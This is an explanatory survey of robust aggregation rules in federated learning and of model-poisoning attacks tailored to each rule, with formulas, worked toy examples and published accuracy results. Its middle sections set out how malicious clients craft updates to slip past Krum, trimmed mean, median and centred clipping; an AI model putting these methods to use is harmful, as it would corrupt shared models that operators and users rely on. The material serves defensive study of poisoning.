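# Robustness of federated learning aggregation rules to attacks tailored to each rule

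## Federated learning and the rules that combine clients' updates

Federated learning trains one machine learning model on data that stays with many separate owners. The owners' devices or computers (the clients) each compute a change to the shared model from their own data, and a central server combines the changes. Google has used federated learning for next-word prediction in its Gboard keyboard, Apple for personalising Siri and WeBank for rating the credit of small firms, according to *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025).

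The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot directly check that a client computed its change honestly. Researchers have designed aggregation rules (the functions that combine the clients' changes) to limit what a dishonest minority can do. Others have then designed attacks against the best known of these rules, including some that exploit one rule in particular. Even if an attacker can beat any single robust rule with an attack made for it, a server that uses several rules might be harder to attack. This intuition depends on the rules failing in different ways, and much of the dispute is over whether they do.

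### One round of training

Fang, Cao and colleagues (2019), in *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning*, divide a round of federated learning into three steps. First, the server sends the current model, a list of d numbers w, to all the clients or a random sample of them. Each client i then trains the model on its own data. In the simplest case it takes one step of gradient descent, wᵢ = w − αgᵢ, where the gradient gᵢ is the direction in which the client's error rises fastest and α sets the step size. Finally, the clients send back their results, and the server combines them with its aggregation rule to produce the model for the next round. A client can send either its new parameters or its gradient. Fang and colleagues treat the two as equivalent for the rules below, and "update", written xᵢ, refers to either.

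The ordinary aggregation rule is the plain average of the n updates. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, needed one line of algebra to show that it can't survive even one malicious client. Suppose client n wants the average to equal some vector U. It sends

xₙ = nU − (x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ₋₁)

and when the server adds everything up, the honest updates cancel and only nU is left to divide by n. If nine honest clients all send 1, a tenth that sends −19 turns the average into −1, and the model moves backwards. Weighting the clients differently doesn't help, since the same cancellation works for any fixed weighted sum in which the malicious client has some weight. Hitting U exactly does require knowing what everyone else sent. Wrecking the model doesn't: a large enough vector in a bad direction will do.

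(The word "Byzantine" in so many of these titles comes from distributed computing, where it describes a machine that may behave in any way at all, through a fault or through malice. Here it means a malicious client.)

### Five robust rules

To avoid that problem, a rule cannot be a weighted sum. A toy example with a one-parameter model and seven clients helps compare the alternatives. Six clients are honest and send 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and 7, which average 3.67. The seventh is malicious and sends 100, which raises the plain average to 17.4.

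Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, picks one client's update and throws the rest away. With f malicious clients among the n, it gives each update a score,

s(i) = Σ ‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖², summed over the n − f − 2 updates xⱼ nearest to xᵢ,

and outputs the update with the lowest score. In the toy case each update has four neighbours that count, and Krum returns 3. The restriction to near neighbours matters. If the score ran over all the updates, malicious clients could cooperate: some would send vectors far away, dragging the overall average with them, and one would send that dragged average, which is by construction the point with the smallest sum of squared distances to everything.

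Krum's guarantee requires that 2f + 2 < n and that the honest updates be independent draws from one distribution centred on the true gradient, with a spread that is small relative to the gradient's length. The condition on spread gets harder to meet as the gradient shrinks near the end of training. A slightly altered version of Krum in *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) tolerates any f below n/2. In *Byzantine Machine Learning*, Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report that practitioners mostly prefer MultiKrum, which averages several of the best-scoring updates. They also derive upper and lower bounds on MultiKrum's worst-case error.

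Two other rules treat each parameter separately. For the k-th parameter, the coordinate-wise median outputs

median of [x₁]ₖ, [x₂]ₖ, …, [xₙ]ₖ

while the trimmed mean drops the largest βn and the smallest βn of those values and outputs

(sum of the remaining values) / ((1 − 2β)n).

The median of the toy updates is 4, and the trimmed mean, dropping one value from each end, is 4.2. Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analysed both rules on the assumption that all clients draw their data from the same source. For the median, they also assumed that gradients have bounded variance and bounded skewness. For the trimmed mean, they needed the stronger assumption that extreme values become exponentially rare. Unlike the median, the trimmed mean also requires someone to guess the malicious share, because β must be at least that large, and a cautious guess lowers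 accuracy.

Both rules tolerate a malicious share below one half, but the theorem for the median lowers that limit by a margin that grows with the number of parameters relative to the number of clients. For a neural network with far more parameters than clients, the margin reduces the limit to zero, so the 2018 guarantee, read literally, covers no malicious clients. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) later gave bounds for both rules that don't depend on the number of parameters.

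The geometric median is the point y that minimises

‖y − x₁‖ + ‖y − x₂‖ + … + ‖y − xₙ‖.

Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, point out that squaring these distances would give the plain average. Without the square, a distant update has no more influence than a near one, which makes the rule robust. With one parameter, the rule is the ordinary median, so the answer in the toy example is again 4. Chen and colleagues first average the updates in batches, then take the geometric median of the batch averages. Their method tolerates malicious clients as long as they make up less than half of the total, the data come from one distribution, and the server knows f.

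Pillutla, Kakade and Harchaoui (2019), in *Robust Aggregation for Federated Learning*, proposed a rule that doesn't require knowing f and that works with secure aggregation. Many federated systems use this cryptographic protocol, under which the server receives only a combined result and so can't compare individual updates. The rule approximates the geometric median through a few rounds of secure averaging, which takes about three times as much communication. It also assumes a weaker attacker, whose malicious clients may send any update but must follow the averaging protocol.

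*The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* (2018) introduced Bulyan to address a weakness in rules that rely on distance. If a model has a million parameters and honest updates vary around their mean with standard deviation σ in each, two honest updates are about 1,414σ apart. A malicious update that equals the honest mean except in one parameter, where it is off by 1,000σ, is no farther from the honest updates than they are from each other, so Krum can accept it.

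Bulyan works in two stages. It runs Krum repeatedly, setting the winner aside each time, until it has θ = n − 2f updates. Then, for each parameter, it outputs

(sum of the θ − 2f selected values nearest to their median) / (θ − 2f).

With seven clients, one of them malicious, Bulyan selects five updates and averages three values per parameter. Its guarantee relies on Krum's assumptions and requires n ≥ 4f + 3, so Bulyan tolerates less than a quarter of the clients being malicious. It is slow because it runs Krum many times per round. Bulyan applies two rules in sequence, so it is an early test of whether combining rules helps.

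These guarantees looked good in early experiments. In 2018 Yin and colleagues trained a classifier of handwritten digits on 40 machines, 5% of which used false labels (every 0 became a 9, every 1 an 8, and so on). Accuracy fell from 88.0% to 76.8% with the plain average, but only to 87.2% with the median and 86.9% with the trimmed mean. False labels are a crude attack, however, and are not tailored to the aggregation rule. In 2019 Fang and colleagues designed harmful updates to defeat Krum and raised the error of a digit classifier from 0.11 to 0.75. This result doesn't contradict the guarantees, because they describe how error scales as data grow and ignore constant factors. A constant factor of a hundred can make a working model useless.

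Later tests haven't found a rule that withstands all attacks equally well. González, Guerraoui and colleagues (2025) used *ByzFL*, a software library for such experiments, to test the trimmed mean with two added protective steps. The test had two malicious clients and ten honest ones whose data differed sharply. The rule did well under one optimised attack but poorly under two others. They recommend judging a rule by its worst result across a set of attacks, which seems right, although that result still depends on which attacks are chosen.

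### What the attacker controls and knows

Papers that reach opposite conclusions about a rule have often just assumed different attackers. These attackers differ in how many clients they control, what they can see of honest updates, and what they know about the rule.

An attacker can take over existing clients or register fake ones. Allouah and colleagues note that no defence can offer a guarantee if the attacker controls half the clients or more. This is because, when two equal groups send contradictory updates, the server cannot determine from the updates which group is honest.

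Theorists usually assume the attacker can see all the honest updates. Fang and colleagues treat this as an upper limit on the threat, because in practice the data and updates are spread across many machines. They also consider a weaker attacker that sees only the data and updates of the clients it controls. An even weaker attacker can only alter training data, while the client's software runs as intended. Fang and colleagues found that such data-only attacks had limited success against robust rules.

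The case for using several rules depends on whether the attacker knows the rule in use. A tailored attack uses the rule's definition to compute the most damaging updates, while a rule-agnostic attack doesn't use it and aims to work against many rules. Keeping the rule secret may be hard because, as Fang and colleagues observe, an operator might publish it to earn users' trust. Secrecy also offers limited protection. When their attacker didn't know the rule, it tailored its updates to a guess, and those updates were still damaging under other rules, to varying degrees.

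In an adaptive attack, the attacker redesigns the attack after learning how the whole defence works, including any random choice the server makes. In 2017, Chen and colleagues assumed an attacker of roughly this strength, one that knows even the server's random bits. They remark that averaging a randomly chosen subset of the updates gives no protection against this attacker, who knows which subset the server will use. Likewise, picking the aggregation rule at random adds uncertainty only if the attacker must commit to its updates before learning which rule was picked.

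Attackers also have different goals. The attacks described so far lower the model's accuracy on everything until it is unusable. A backdoor attack adds a specific error and leaves the model's ordinary behaviour unchanged. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that reads a stop sign as a speed limit when the sign carries a certain sticker. A backdoored model can score as well as a clean one on a normal test, so a rule's success in protecting overall accuracy is poor evidence that it prevents backdoors.

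### Heterogeneity, or room to hide

Every original guarantee above assumes that honest clients hold similar data, but real clients' data differ. One hospital may treat mostly children and another mostly elderly patients, so their honest updates point in different directions. This heterogeneity harms robust rules even without an attacker. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) gives a minimal example in which an odd number of clients, all honest, each hold +1 or −1, with one value held by one more client than the other. The true average is close to 0, but Krum, the median and the geometric median all output the majority value and ignore almost half the clients.

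Heterogeneity also lets a malicious client shift the result by copying an honest update. In the toy case, suppose the seventh client sends 1 instead of 100, matching one of the honest clients. The median and the trimmed mean both drop to 3 and Krum drops to 2, against an honest average of 3.67. The plain average is 3.29, closer to the honest average than any of them. No filter can distinguish the malicious update from the honest one it copies. If the honest clients had all sent about the same value, copying one of them would have had little effect.

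In Karimireddy and colleagues' mimic attack, all the malicious clients copy one honest client, round after round, which gives its data too much weight relative to everyone else's. The attacker has to see that client's updates but doesn't need to know the aggregation rule. The table gives their 2020 results on handwritten digits, as test accuracy in per cent. The runs without malicious clients used 20 clients and data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The mimic runs used balanced digits and 25 clients, five of them malicious.

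| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, differing data | Mimic, similar data | Mimic, differing data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.79 | 98.75 | 93.20 | 92.73 |
| Krum | 97.95 | 89.90 | 90.36 | 37.33 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.72 | 80.36 | 90.80 | 64.27 |
| Geometric median | 98.62 | 82.60 | 92.92 | 78.93 |
| Centred clipping | 98.78 | 98.78 | 93.16 | 91.53 |

When clients held different data and there was no attacker, the three older robust rules produced models that in effect recognised only the two or three most common digits. Under the mimic attack, all three did worse than no defence. Centred clipping, which shortens any update that lies too far from a running estimate of the average, worked well in both settings. Computing each update from more examples fixes a similar problem when clients hold similar data, but it doesn't help here because the clients' true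 gradients differ.

Karimireddy and colleagues proposed a pre-aggregation step as a remedy. The server averages the updates in small random groups, then applies a robust rule to the group averages, which are more alike than the individual updates. Allouah and colleagues have a different step for the same purpose.

No algorithm can prevent all of the damage. Let G² be a bound on heterogeneity, meaning that the average squared distance between the honest clients' gradients and their mean is at most G². Allouah and colleagues, drawing on a result by Karimireddy and colleagues, state that no learning algorithm can guarantee a worst-case error below the order of (f/n)·G². The error here is the squared length of the honest clients' average gradient at the final model, which would be zero if training had fully succeeded. This limit applies however many rules the server uses. Adding rules can at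 best bring the error closer to the limit or make it harder for an attacker to keep the error above it.

### Where researchers part

In a randomised defence, the server draws its rule from a pool in each round, so an attacker has to prepare updates without knowing which rule will be applied to them. An adaptive server instead chooses a rule, or chains several, based on the updates it receives.

Both camps need rules that fail under different attacks, but some of the attack literature suggests that the rules often fail under the same ones. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) describes small, coordinated shifts, kept within the normal scatter of honest updates, that get past both Krum and the trimmed mean. They also get past Bulyan, which combines those two rules. Fang and colleagues report that their attack on Krum also works against Bulyan.

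Allouah and colleagues, and more recently Bareilles and colleagues, try to make aggregation safe with a single rule whose error has a proven limit under any attack. They express this limit using a number called the robustness coefficient (κ). The limit holds even if the attacker knows the rule, so it doesn't depend on hiding or varying the rule.

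## How an attack is tailored to one rule

An attacker who knows the aggregation rule can run it privately on a harmful update and adjust the update based on the result. Suppose five honest clients send 0.2, 0.8, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.9, which average 1.0. Two malicious clients both send x, which the attacker chooses to make the result as low as possible. With seven clients, two of them malicious, Krum scores each update by its distances to its three nearest neighbours and selects the one with the lowest score, while the trimmed mean drops two values from each end and averages the rest.

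| x | Krum score of the client at 0.2 | Krum score of the client at 0.8 | Krum returns | Trimmed mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.440 | 0.490 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| −0.05 | 0.485 | 0.490 | 0.2 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| −0.06 | 0.495 | 0.490 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.8 |
| −1 | 1.810 | 0.490 | 0.8 | 0.67 | 0.8 |

With x = 0, the malicious pair sits close to the honest client at 0.2 and lowers its score just enough for it to win. Krum then returns 0.2, which is much worse than the plain average of all seven numbers (0.71). With x = −1 the pair is too far away to count among that client's neighbours, and Krum returns 0.8. The bolder attack does less harm. The client at 0.2 wins only while

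2(0.2 − x)² + 0.36 < 0.49,

that is, while x stays above about −0.055. Tailoring an attack to Krum means finding that edge. A real model has far too many parameters for such a tidy inequality, so attackers find the edge by search.

The trimmed mean and the median have no such edge. Any x below 0.2 gives the same result, whether it is −0.06 or −1,000,000, so the attacker only needs to know which direction to push the result.

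### Pushing the model backwards

Fang and colleagues turned this idea into an optimisation problem in 2019. Let v be a list with one entry per parameter: +1 if honest training would raise the parameter in this round, −1 if it would lower it. Let A be the aggregate the server would compute if every client were honest, and A′ the aggregate it computes under attack. The attacker chooses its f updates to

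maximise v · (A − A′), where A′ = rule(malicious updates, honest updates).

The product sums over all parameters how far the attack has pushed the model against its honest direction. The attacker solves the problem again in each round and relies on the pushes accumulating across rounds.

The direction is essential for some rules. Fang and colleagues also tried moving the aggregate as far as possible in any direction. On handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) with a simple linear classifier, this left the error at 0.10 under the trimmed mean and 0.12 under the median, no worse than without an attack. The directed version raised the error to 0.52 and 0.29. Krum had high error under both versions, 0.87 undirected and 0.80 directed.

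Krum is awkward to optimise against because its output jumps from one client's update to another's. Fang and colleagues therefore made two simplifications. They restricted the main malicious update to the form

w′ = w − λv,

where w is the current shared model and λ is a single number that sets the size of the push. They also made the other f − 1 malicious updates near-copies of w′. The copies count as close neighbours, so w′ needs to be reasonably near only n − 2f − 1 honest updates. With 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, Krum looks at 78 neighbours. The copies supply 19 of these at almost no distance, which leaves 59 honest ones.

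The remaining task is to find the largest λ for which Krum still picks w′. Fang and colleagues proved a ceiling for it:

λ ≤ √(S / ((n − 2f − 1)d)) + D / √d.

Here d is the number of parameters, D is the largest distance from any honest update to the current model, and S is the lowest score among the honest updates, counting only honest neighbours. To be selected, w′ must have a total squared distance of at most S to its n − 2f − 1 honest neighbours, so at least one of them lies within √(S / (n − 2f − 1)) of w′. That neighbour is also within D of the current model, so the distance from the current model to w′, which is λ√d, is at most D + √(S / (n − 2f − 1)). Both terms grow as honest updates spread out, so heterogeneity raises the upper bound on λ.

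The search starts at the upper bound on λ and halves λ until Krum picks w′ or λ falls below 0.00001. In the seven-client example, requiring Krum to pick a malicious update would stop the search at x = 0.2, because below that Krum returns the honest client's 0.2, which does the same damage.

Attacking the trimmed mean requires no search. If honest training would raise a parameter, the malicious clients all send values below the smallest honest one, and if it would lower the parameter, they send values above the largest. Fang and colleagues state that this is the best possible solution to their problem for the trimmed mean, and they reuse it for the median. Any such value works equally well, so the malicious clients stay within a factor of two of the smallest or largest honest value to avoid standing out.

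All of this assumes that the attacker sees every honest update. An attacker that sees only its own clients computes the updates they would have sent honestly and uses their average to estimate v. With a neural network on MNIST and the trimmed mean, this estimate had the right sign for 72% of parameters when there were 50 clients and for 76% when there were 100. Against Krum, the attacker then runs the rule on its own clients' honest updates plus the crafted one, adding more copies of the crafted update if no λ works. Against the other two rules, it sends values three to four standard deviations from the average, where it guesses the honest range ends.

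### Searching for the edge more carefully

Halving λ until Krum accepts can waste up to half of the available push. If the edge is at 1.9 and the search tries 2 and then 1, it stops at 1. In 2021, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr, in *Manipulating the Byzantine*, replaced this with a search that keeps going. Their malicious clients all send

honest average + γp,

where p is a fixed harmful direction and γ is the size of the push. The search starts with a large γ. It lowers γ when the attack fails a test and raises it when the attack passes, halving the step each time, until γ barely changes.

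Only the test depends on the rule. For Krum, the attack passes if Krum selects a malicious update. MultiKrum, Bulyan and adaptive federated averaging (AFA) each select a set of updates before combining them, so the attack passes if the set includes all f malicious updates. AFA selects its set by discarding updates whose direction differs too much from a weighted average of all the updates. For the trimmed mean and the median, the attacker looks for the γ that moves the aggregate farthest from the honest average.

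Shejwalkar and Houmansadr considered three choices of p: the reverse of the honest average, the reverse of its signs, and the negative of each parameter's standard deviation across clients. The best choice varied with the dataset. On MNIST with Krum, reversing the signs cut accuracy by 24.1 points, while reversing the average raised it by 4.7. Because the attacker can't know in advance which choice is best, it tries them in a small simulated federation. If 20 of 100 real clients are malicious, it uses their data to simulate 20 honest and 4 malicious clients, then picks the direction that does the most damage. In Shejwalkar and Houmansadr's tests, the direction chosen this way also did the most damage in the real system.

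The search takes little computation. Narrowing γ from a range of 10 down to 0.00001 takes about twenty trial runs of the rule per round, and the attacker only has to recompute the distances that involve its own updates. The rehearsal probably takes more computation, since it involves training small models, but data poisoning can take far more. Fang and colleagues ran one such attack for ten days on a graphics processor to produce 240 poisoned images, which raised the error under the plain average only from 0.10 to 0.15.

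In *Covert Model Poisoning Against Federated Learning*, Wei, Li and colleagues (2021) attacked Krum by gradient descent towards a wrong model chosen in advance, such as one that reads a 9 as an 8. Their goal was a specific error rather than general failure. Using a rougher version of Krum's constraint cut the computation by 73% and lowered the attack's success rate only from about 90% to 87%.

### How much accuracy the attacks cost

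Most of the 2019 experiments by Fang and colleagues used 100 clients with moderately different data, and 20 of the clients were malicious. With small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST) and an attacker that saw only its own clients, a neural network's error rose from 0.16 to 0.90 under Krum, from 0.10 to 0.26 under the trimmed mean and from 0.09 to 0.21 under the median. With images of tumour tissue, the error rose from 0.29 to 0.73 under Krum, from 0.17 to 0.69 under the trimmed mean and from 0.17 to 0.57 under the median. On a small breast cancer dataset with only 30 features, the error did not exceed 0.18 under any rule.

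As a control, malicious clients sent random values drawn from the distribution of honest updates. This had almost no effect on the digits, so the harm came from the design of the tailored updates and not just from the presence of 20 malicious clients. The tailored attacks became effective once malicious clients made up more than about 10 to 15% of the total. The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (2019) cited these results to suggest that robust rules may need more testing in practice, because their guarantees may depend on assumptions that often fail.

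Two years later, Shejwalkar and Houmansadr tested their attacks on harder images and more rules. The table gives their results for AlexNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The federation had 50 clients with similar data, a fifth of them malicious. Losses are in percentage points of accuracy. The attacker sees all honest updates except in the column where they are hidden. In the last column, the server uses only 10 of the 50 clients each round.

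| Rule | Accuracy without attack | Loss, 2019 attack | Loss, 2021 tailored attack | Same, honest updates hidden | Same, 10 of 50 clients per round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 53.5 | 21.8 | 43.6 | 43.1 | 34.0 |
| MultiKrum | 67.6 | 12.6 | 36.8 | 35.3 | 22.2 |
| Bulyan | 66.9 | 12.3 | 45.6 | 34.6 | 28.8 |
| Trimmed mean | 67.7 | 15.8 | 45.8 | 45.0 | 14.0 |
| Median | 65.5 | 12.9 | 40.9 | 39.1 | 20.3 |
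| AFA | 66.8 | 7.0 | 47.0 | 46.8 | 41.4 |

Krum lost 43.6 points, which reduced it to random guessing. Even 5% malicious clients were enough to do this. The comparison with the 2019 attack is somewhat unfair for MultiKrum, Bulyan and AFA, because the earlier attack used its version tailored to Krum against all three.

Hiding the honest updates made little difference in most rows, but the effect depends on the data. In FEMNIST, a set of handwritten characters, each client holds one person's handwriting, so clients differ a lot. Hiding the honest updates there cut the loss under Krum from 30.0 points to 2.9. Using only some of the clients each round also helped, because in many rounds the server happened to pick few malicious ones.

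Attacks reduce accuracy less on easy tasks. On MNIST, the tailored attack lowered accuracy by only 4.4 points for the median and 2.5 for AFA. The 2019 attack on the trimmed mean lowered it by only 1.8 points, although Fang and colleagues had measured a rise in error from 0.06 to 0.23 on the same digits with the same number of clients. The main reason is probably that Fang and colleagues gave clients skewed data, while Shejwalkar and Houmansadr divided the digits evenly.

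Shejwalkar and Houmansadr also attacked a defence that Fang and colleagues had proposed. The server uses a small validation set to check how much worse the aggregate performs with each update than without it, then removes the f updates that look most harmful. In the 2019 tests, a version that measured loss reduced the trimmed mean's error under attack from 0.23 to 0.12, the level without an attack, but reduced Krum's only from 0.72 to 0.58.

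The 2021 attack on this defence sends enormous updates. The robust rule used inside the check discards all of them, so leaving one out makes no visible difference, and malicious and honest updates get nearly equal scores. The server then keeps some of the enormous updates, and accuracy collapses, falling by 89.2 percentage points to about 3% on a dataset of shopping records. This reasoning seems to hold only if the server averages the updates it keeps. Fang and colleagues had described passing them through the robust rule again, which should remove such extreme values. The collapse is therefore weak evidence about the defence as first proposed.

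### Centred clipping

The same sequence of rule and attack repeated itself with centred clipping, the rule that did best in the 2020 tests on clients with differing data. Under this rule, each honest client sends a running average of its recent gradients, known as momentum. The server takes the previous round's aggregate, c, as a reference point and replaces each update x with

c + min(1, τ / ‖x − c‖)(x − c).

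This shortens only updates that lie more than τ from c. The server then averages the results.

*Byzantines can also Learn from History* (Özfatura et al., 2022) identifies two weaknesses in this formula. First, the attacker can work out c, because the server broadcasts the model every round and the difference between two successive models, divided by the learning rate, gives the last aggregate. Older attacks placed their updates around the current honest average, which lies some way from c, so clipping removed part of the harm. An attack centred on c avoids this. Second, the formula checks only the length of x − c, not its direction.

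To attack centered clipping, the malicious clients compute a target point, which is a weighted average of the previous aggregate c (90%) and the current honest average (10%). They take a vector of length 1 at right angles to that target, add it to c and send the result. The server limits each update's distance from c to a threshold τ. With τ = 1, the malicious update passes unchanged. With τ = 0.1, the server shortens the added vector to a tenth of its length but keeps its direction. The poisoned aggregate then becomes the reference point for the next round.

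The attacker needs to know the learning rate and, in these experiments, saw all the honest clients' data. The paper describes the attacker as not knowing which rule the server uses, but the default settings put the malicious updates exactly at centred clipping's reference point, so it makes sense to count the attack as tailored to that rule.

With 25 clients, five of them malicious, and similar data across clients, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by nearly 35 points under the momentum setting that the rule's designers had recommended. Accuracy fell by about 40 points on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, and by 5 to 7 points on Fashion-MNIST.

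Özfatura and colleagues argue that a sideways push does so much harm because it points the same way round after round. They tested this on an older attack, from *A Little Is Enough*, which shifts each parameter by a multiple of its standard deviation across clients. The direction of that shift hardly changed between rounds, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.94, where 1 means the same direction. When they reversed the shift's sign every other round, training under the trimmed mean proceeded normally.

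This may also explain why the 2021 attack did almost three times as much damage to the trimmed mean on CIFAR-10 as Fang and colleagues' attack, even though theirs already achieves the largest possible backward push within a single round. The 2021 attack pushed along the standard deviations, which change slowly, whereas the honest direction that Fang and colleagues reversed can change from round to round. If this explanation is right, the best attack for a single round isn't the most harmful one overall.

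Özfatura and colleagues also proposed a repair. The server sorts clients into small groups, partly at random, and clips the groups one after another. It moves the reference point each time so that malicious clients can't predict where it will be. Accuracy under their own attack returned to nearly normal, but the tests used only that attack and four older ones, none of which had been redesigned for the repaired rule.

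### Attacks on newer defences

In 2024, researchers returned to the optimisation approach and used a single framework to derive a customised attack for each of several newer robust rules. The attacks broke these rules on multiple datasets and under different assumptions about what the attacker knows.

*Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency* (2024) attributed the weakness of earlier attacks to malicious updates that cancel out between rounds, much as Özfatura and colleagues had. Its attack keeps the malicious updates consistent over time, needs no information about honest clients and broke eight defences on five datasets. The paper then designed new defences against this attack and adapted the attack to break those too. This is evidence that a defence designed for one known attack may not last, but it is a fairly mild test of defence because the same team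 designed both the attack and the defences.

Some recent defences also build on rules for which tailored attacks already exist. In *Practical Framework for Privacy-Preserving and Byzantine-robust Federated Learning*, Zhang, Fang and colleagues (2025) compress the updates before running MultiKrum or a similar filter, so that two servers can compare them quickly without either seeing their contents. They report almost the same robustness as the original filters. Because the compression roughly preserves distances, an update that gets past MultiKrum will probably also get past the compressed version. However, the framework limits the size of the updates that survive the filter, which might reduce the harm.

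Fang and colleagues' attack on Krum requires malicious clients to send near-copies of one another's updates. But *XFED* (2026) attacks robust rules with malicious clients that do not collude.

### Rules that leave an attacker little room

Tailored attacks have followed many published rules, often within a few years. This doesn't show that one exists for every possible rule, partly because researchers are more likely to publish attacks that work. An easy counterexample is a server that ignores its clients, which is immune but useless. More importantly, a tailored attack relies on differences among honest updates. If a majority of clients honestly sent the same update, the median would return it whatever the others sent.

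Divide-and-conquer, a rule that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed themselves, illustrates this. The server picks a random subset of the parameters (10,000 in the experiments) and finds the direction along which the clients' updates vary most. It then discards the updates that lie farthest out in that direction and averages the rest. The idea is that malicious updates must differ from honest ones in some consistent direction to do harm, and that the updates will vary unusually widely along that direction.

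By the supporting theorem, the server can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their averages is at least 6σ²n/f, where σ² is an upper bound on the variance of the updates within each group. Below that threshold, malicious updates may get through, but their average can't be very far from the honest average.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr then tailored an attack to their own rule, searching for the largest perturbation at which the rule still accepted all the malicious updates. The attacker knew the method and saw every honest update but didn't know which parameters the server had sampled. Tailoring the attack to the rule gained very little in these tests. With a fifth of the clients malicious and similar data across clients, the attack lowered accuracy on CIFAR-10 by 6.1 points with AlexNet and 6.3 with a larger network, and by less than 2 points on MNIST and on the shopping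 records.

On FEMNIST, where handwriting differs between clients, the same attack lowered accuracy by 78.6 points from 86.6. Honest updates point in many directions, so σ² is large and, by the theorem, malicious updates can be much farther from the honest average. When the attacker could not see the honest updates, accuracy fell by 10.2 points. The rule was the same in both cases, and the difference came from how well the attacker could locate the edge of what the rule accepts.

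## The case for drawing the rule at random from a pool

Ramezani-Kebrya, Tabrizian and colleagues (2022), in *MixTailor*, made the main case for a server that keeps a pool of rules and draws one in each round, after the updates have arrived. They assume an attacker that sees all the honest clients' data and updates, coordinates the malicious clients, and may know every rule in the pool. It can't see the server's random number generator, so it has to choose its updates before it knows which rule will be drawn.

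### Why a random rule can beat the best fixed one

Suppose the pool contains only Krum and the coordinate-wise median. The malicious clients all send the average of the honest updates, reversed and multiplied by a factor ε, the attack scale. With a small ε, the malicious updates are close to the honest ones, so Krum may well select one of them, while the median barely moves. With a large ε, Krum does not select them, but the median shifts about as far as it can.

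The table puts invented numbers on the damage per round. The last two columns give the average damage when the server draws its rule.

| Attack | Always Krum | Always the median | Even draw | Krum with probability 5/12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small scale | 8 | 1 | 4.5 | 3.9 |
| Large scale | 1 | 6 | 3.5 | 3.9 |

If the server always uses Krum, the attacker picks the small scale and does 8 units of damage. If it always uses the median, the attacker picks the large scale and does 6, so 6 is the best a fixed rule can manage. Now let the server draw Krum with probability p. The small-scale attack costs 8p + (1 − p) on average, which rises with p. The large-scale attack costs p + 6(1 − p), which falls. The server does best where the two are equal:

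1 + 7p = 6 − 5p, so p = 5/12,

and the expected damage is 47/12, or about 3.9, whichever attack arrives.

This depends on the attacker choosing a scale before the server draws the rule. If the server's random numbers leaked, the attacker could use the small scale against Krum and the large one against the median. The expected damage would then be (5/12) × 8 + (7/12) × 6, or about 6.8, which is worse than using the median every time.

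The gain also depends on the list of attacks. If the list included an attack that causes a loss of 5 under either rule, the expected loss from that attack would be 5p + 5(1 − p) = 5 for any p the server chose, so no mix could do better than 5. Drawing would still beat the best fixed rule, but by only 1 unit instead of 2.1. If the new attack caused a loss of 6 under either rule, drawing would do no better than always using the median. The case for a random pool therefore assumes that no such attack exists, or at least that nobody can find it.

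Game theorists call a random choice of this kind a mixed strategy. As Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues point out, the textbook theory doesn't quite apply, because neither the server nor the attacker knows how much damage each attack does to each rule. MixTailor therefore draws every rule with the same probability, while *Mixed Nash for Robust Federated Learning* (2024) uses a simulated game instead. Equal probabilities are a reasonable default, but they can do worse than a single rule. If the small-scale attack did 12 damage to Krum instead of 8, the average damage under an even draw would be 6.5, slightly more than under the median alone.

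### The procedure

In each round of MixTailor, the server draws one rule from its pool uniformly at random, applies it to all the updates, and moves the model by the result. The method requires that fewer than half of the clients be malicious. The server needs an upper bound on their number and a source of random numbers that the attacker can't predict, but it doesn't need its own clean data or a record of each client's past behavior. An operator can add any deterministic robust rule to the pool later.

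Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues criticize much of the earlier literature for fixing the attack in advance and then choosing a rule to counter it. This makes the rule look more robust than it is, since a real attacker will eventually find out which rule the server uses.

They also argue that randomness inside a single rule isn't enough. If a server runs Krum on a random subset of the updates, for instance, an attacker can subsample the same way in its own trial runs and still exploit how Krum chooses. A random draw between Krum and the median changes the kind of computation the attacker has to defeat.

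### How many rules may fail

For any given attack, some rules in the pool will fail and others won't. Ramezani-Kebrya and colleagues derived a condition under which the mix as a whole still trains the model. Count a rule as defeated if its average output under the attack has a negative dot product with the true gradient, so that a step based on it increases the model's error. If the attack defeats q of the M rules, the mix is resilient when

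M/q > 1 + λL/β.

Here λ is the maximum possible length of a defeated rule's average output, and L is an upper limit on the length of the true gradient. The quantity β, which measures progress, is the smallest dot product between the true gradient and the average output of any undefeated rule.

The derivation takes only a few lines. A defeated rule does the most harm when its output is as long as possible and points exactly the wrong way, which makes its dot product with the gradient −λL. An undefeated rule contributes at least β. Averaged over the draw, the dot product is at least

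((M − q)/M) × β − (q/M) × λL.

The model improves on average if this quantity is positive, and rearranging gives the condition. The result also requires that the mix's outputs not be far longer than honest gradients.

Suppose the ratio λL/β is 3, so that the harm a defeated rule can do is three times the good an undefeated rule is guaranteed to do. Then M/q must exceed 4, which means fewer than a quarter of the rules may fail. This allows at most 15 failures in a pool of 64, one in a pool of five, and none in a pool of four.

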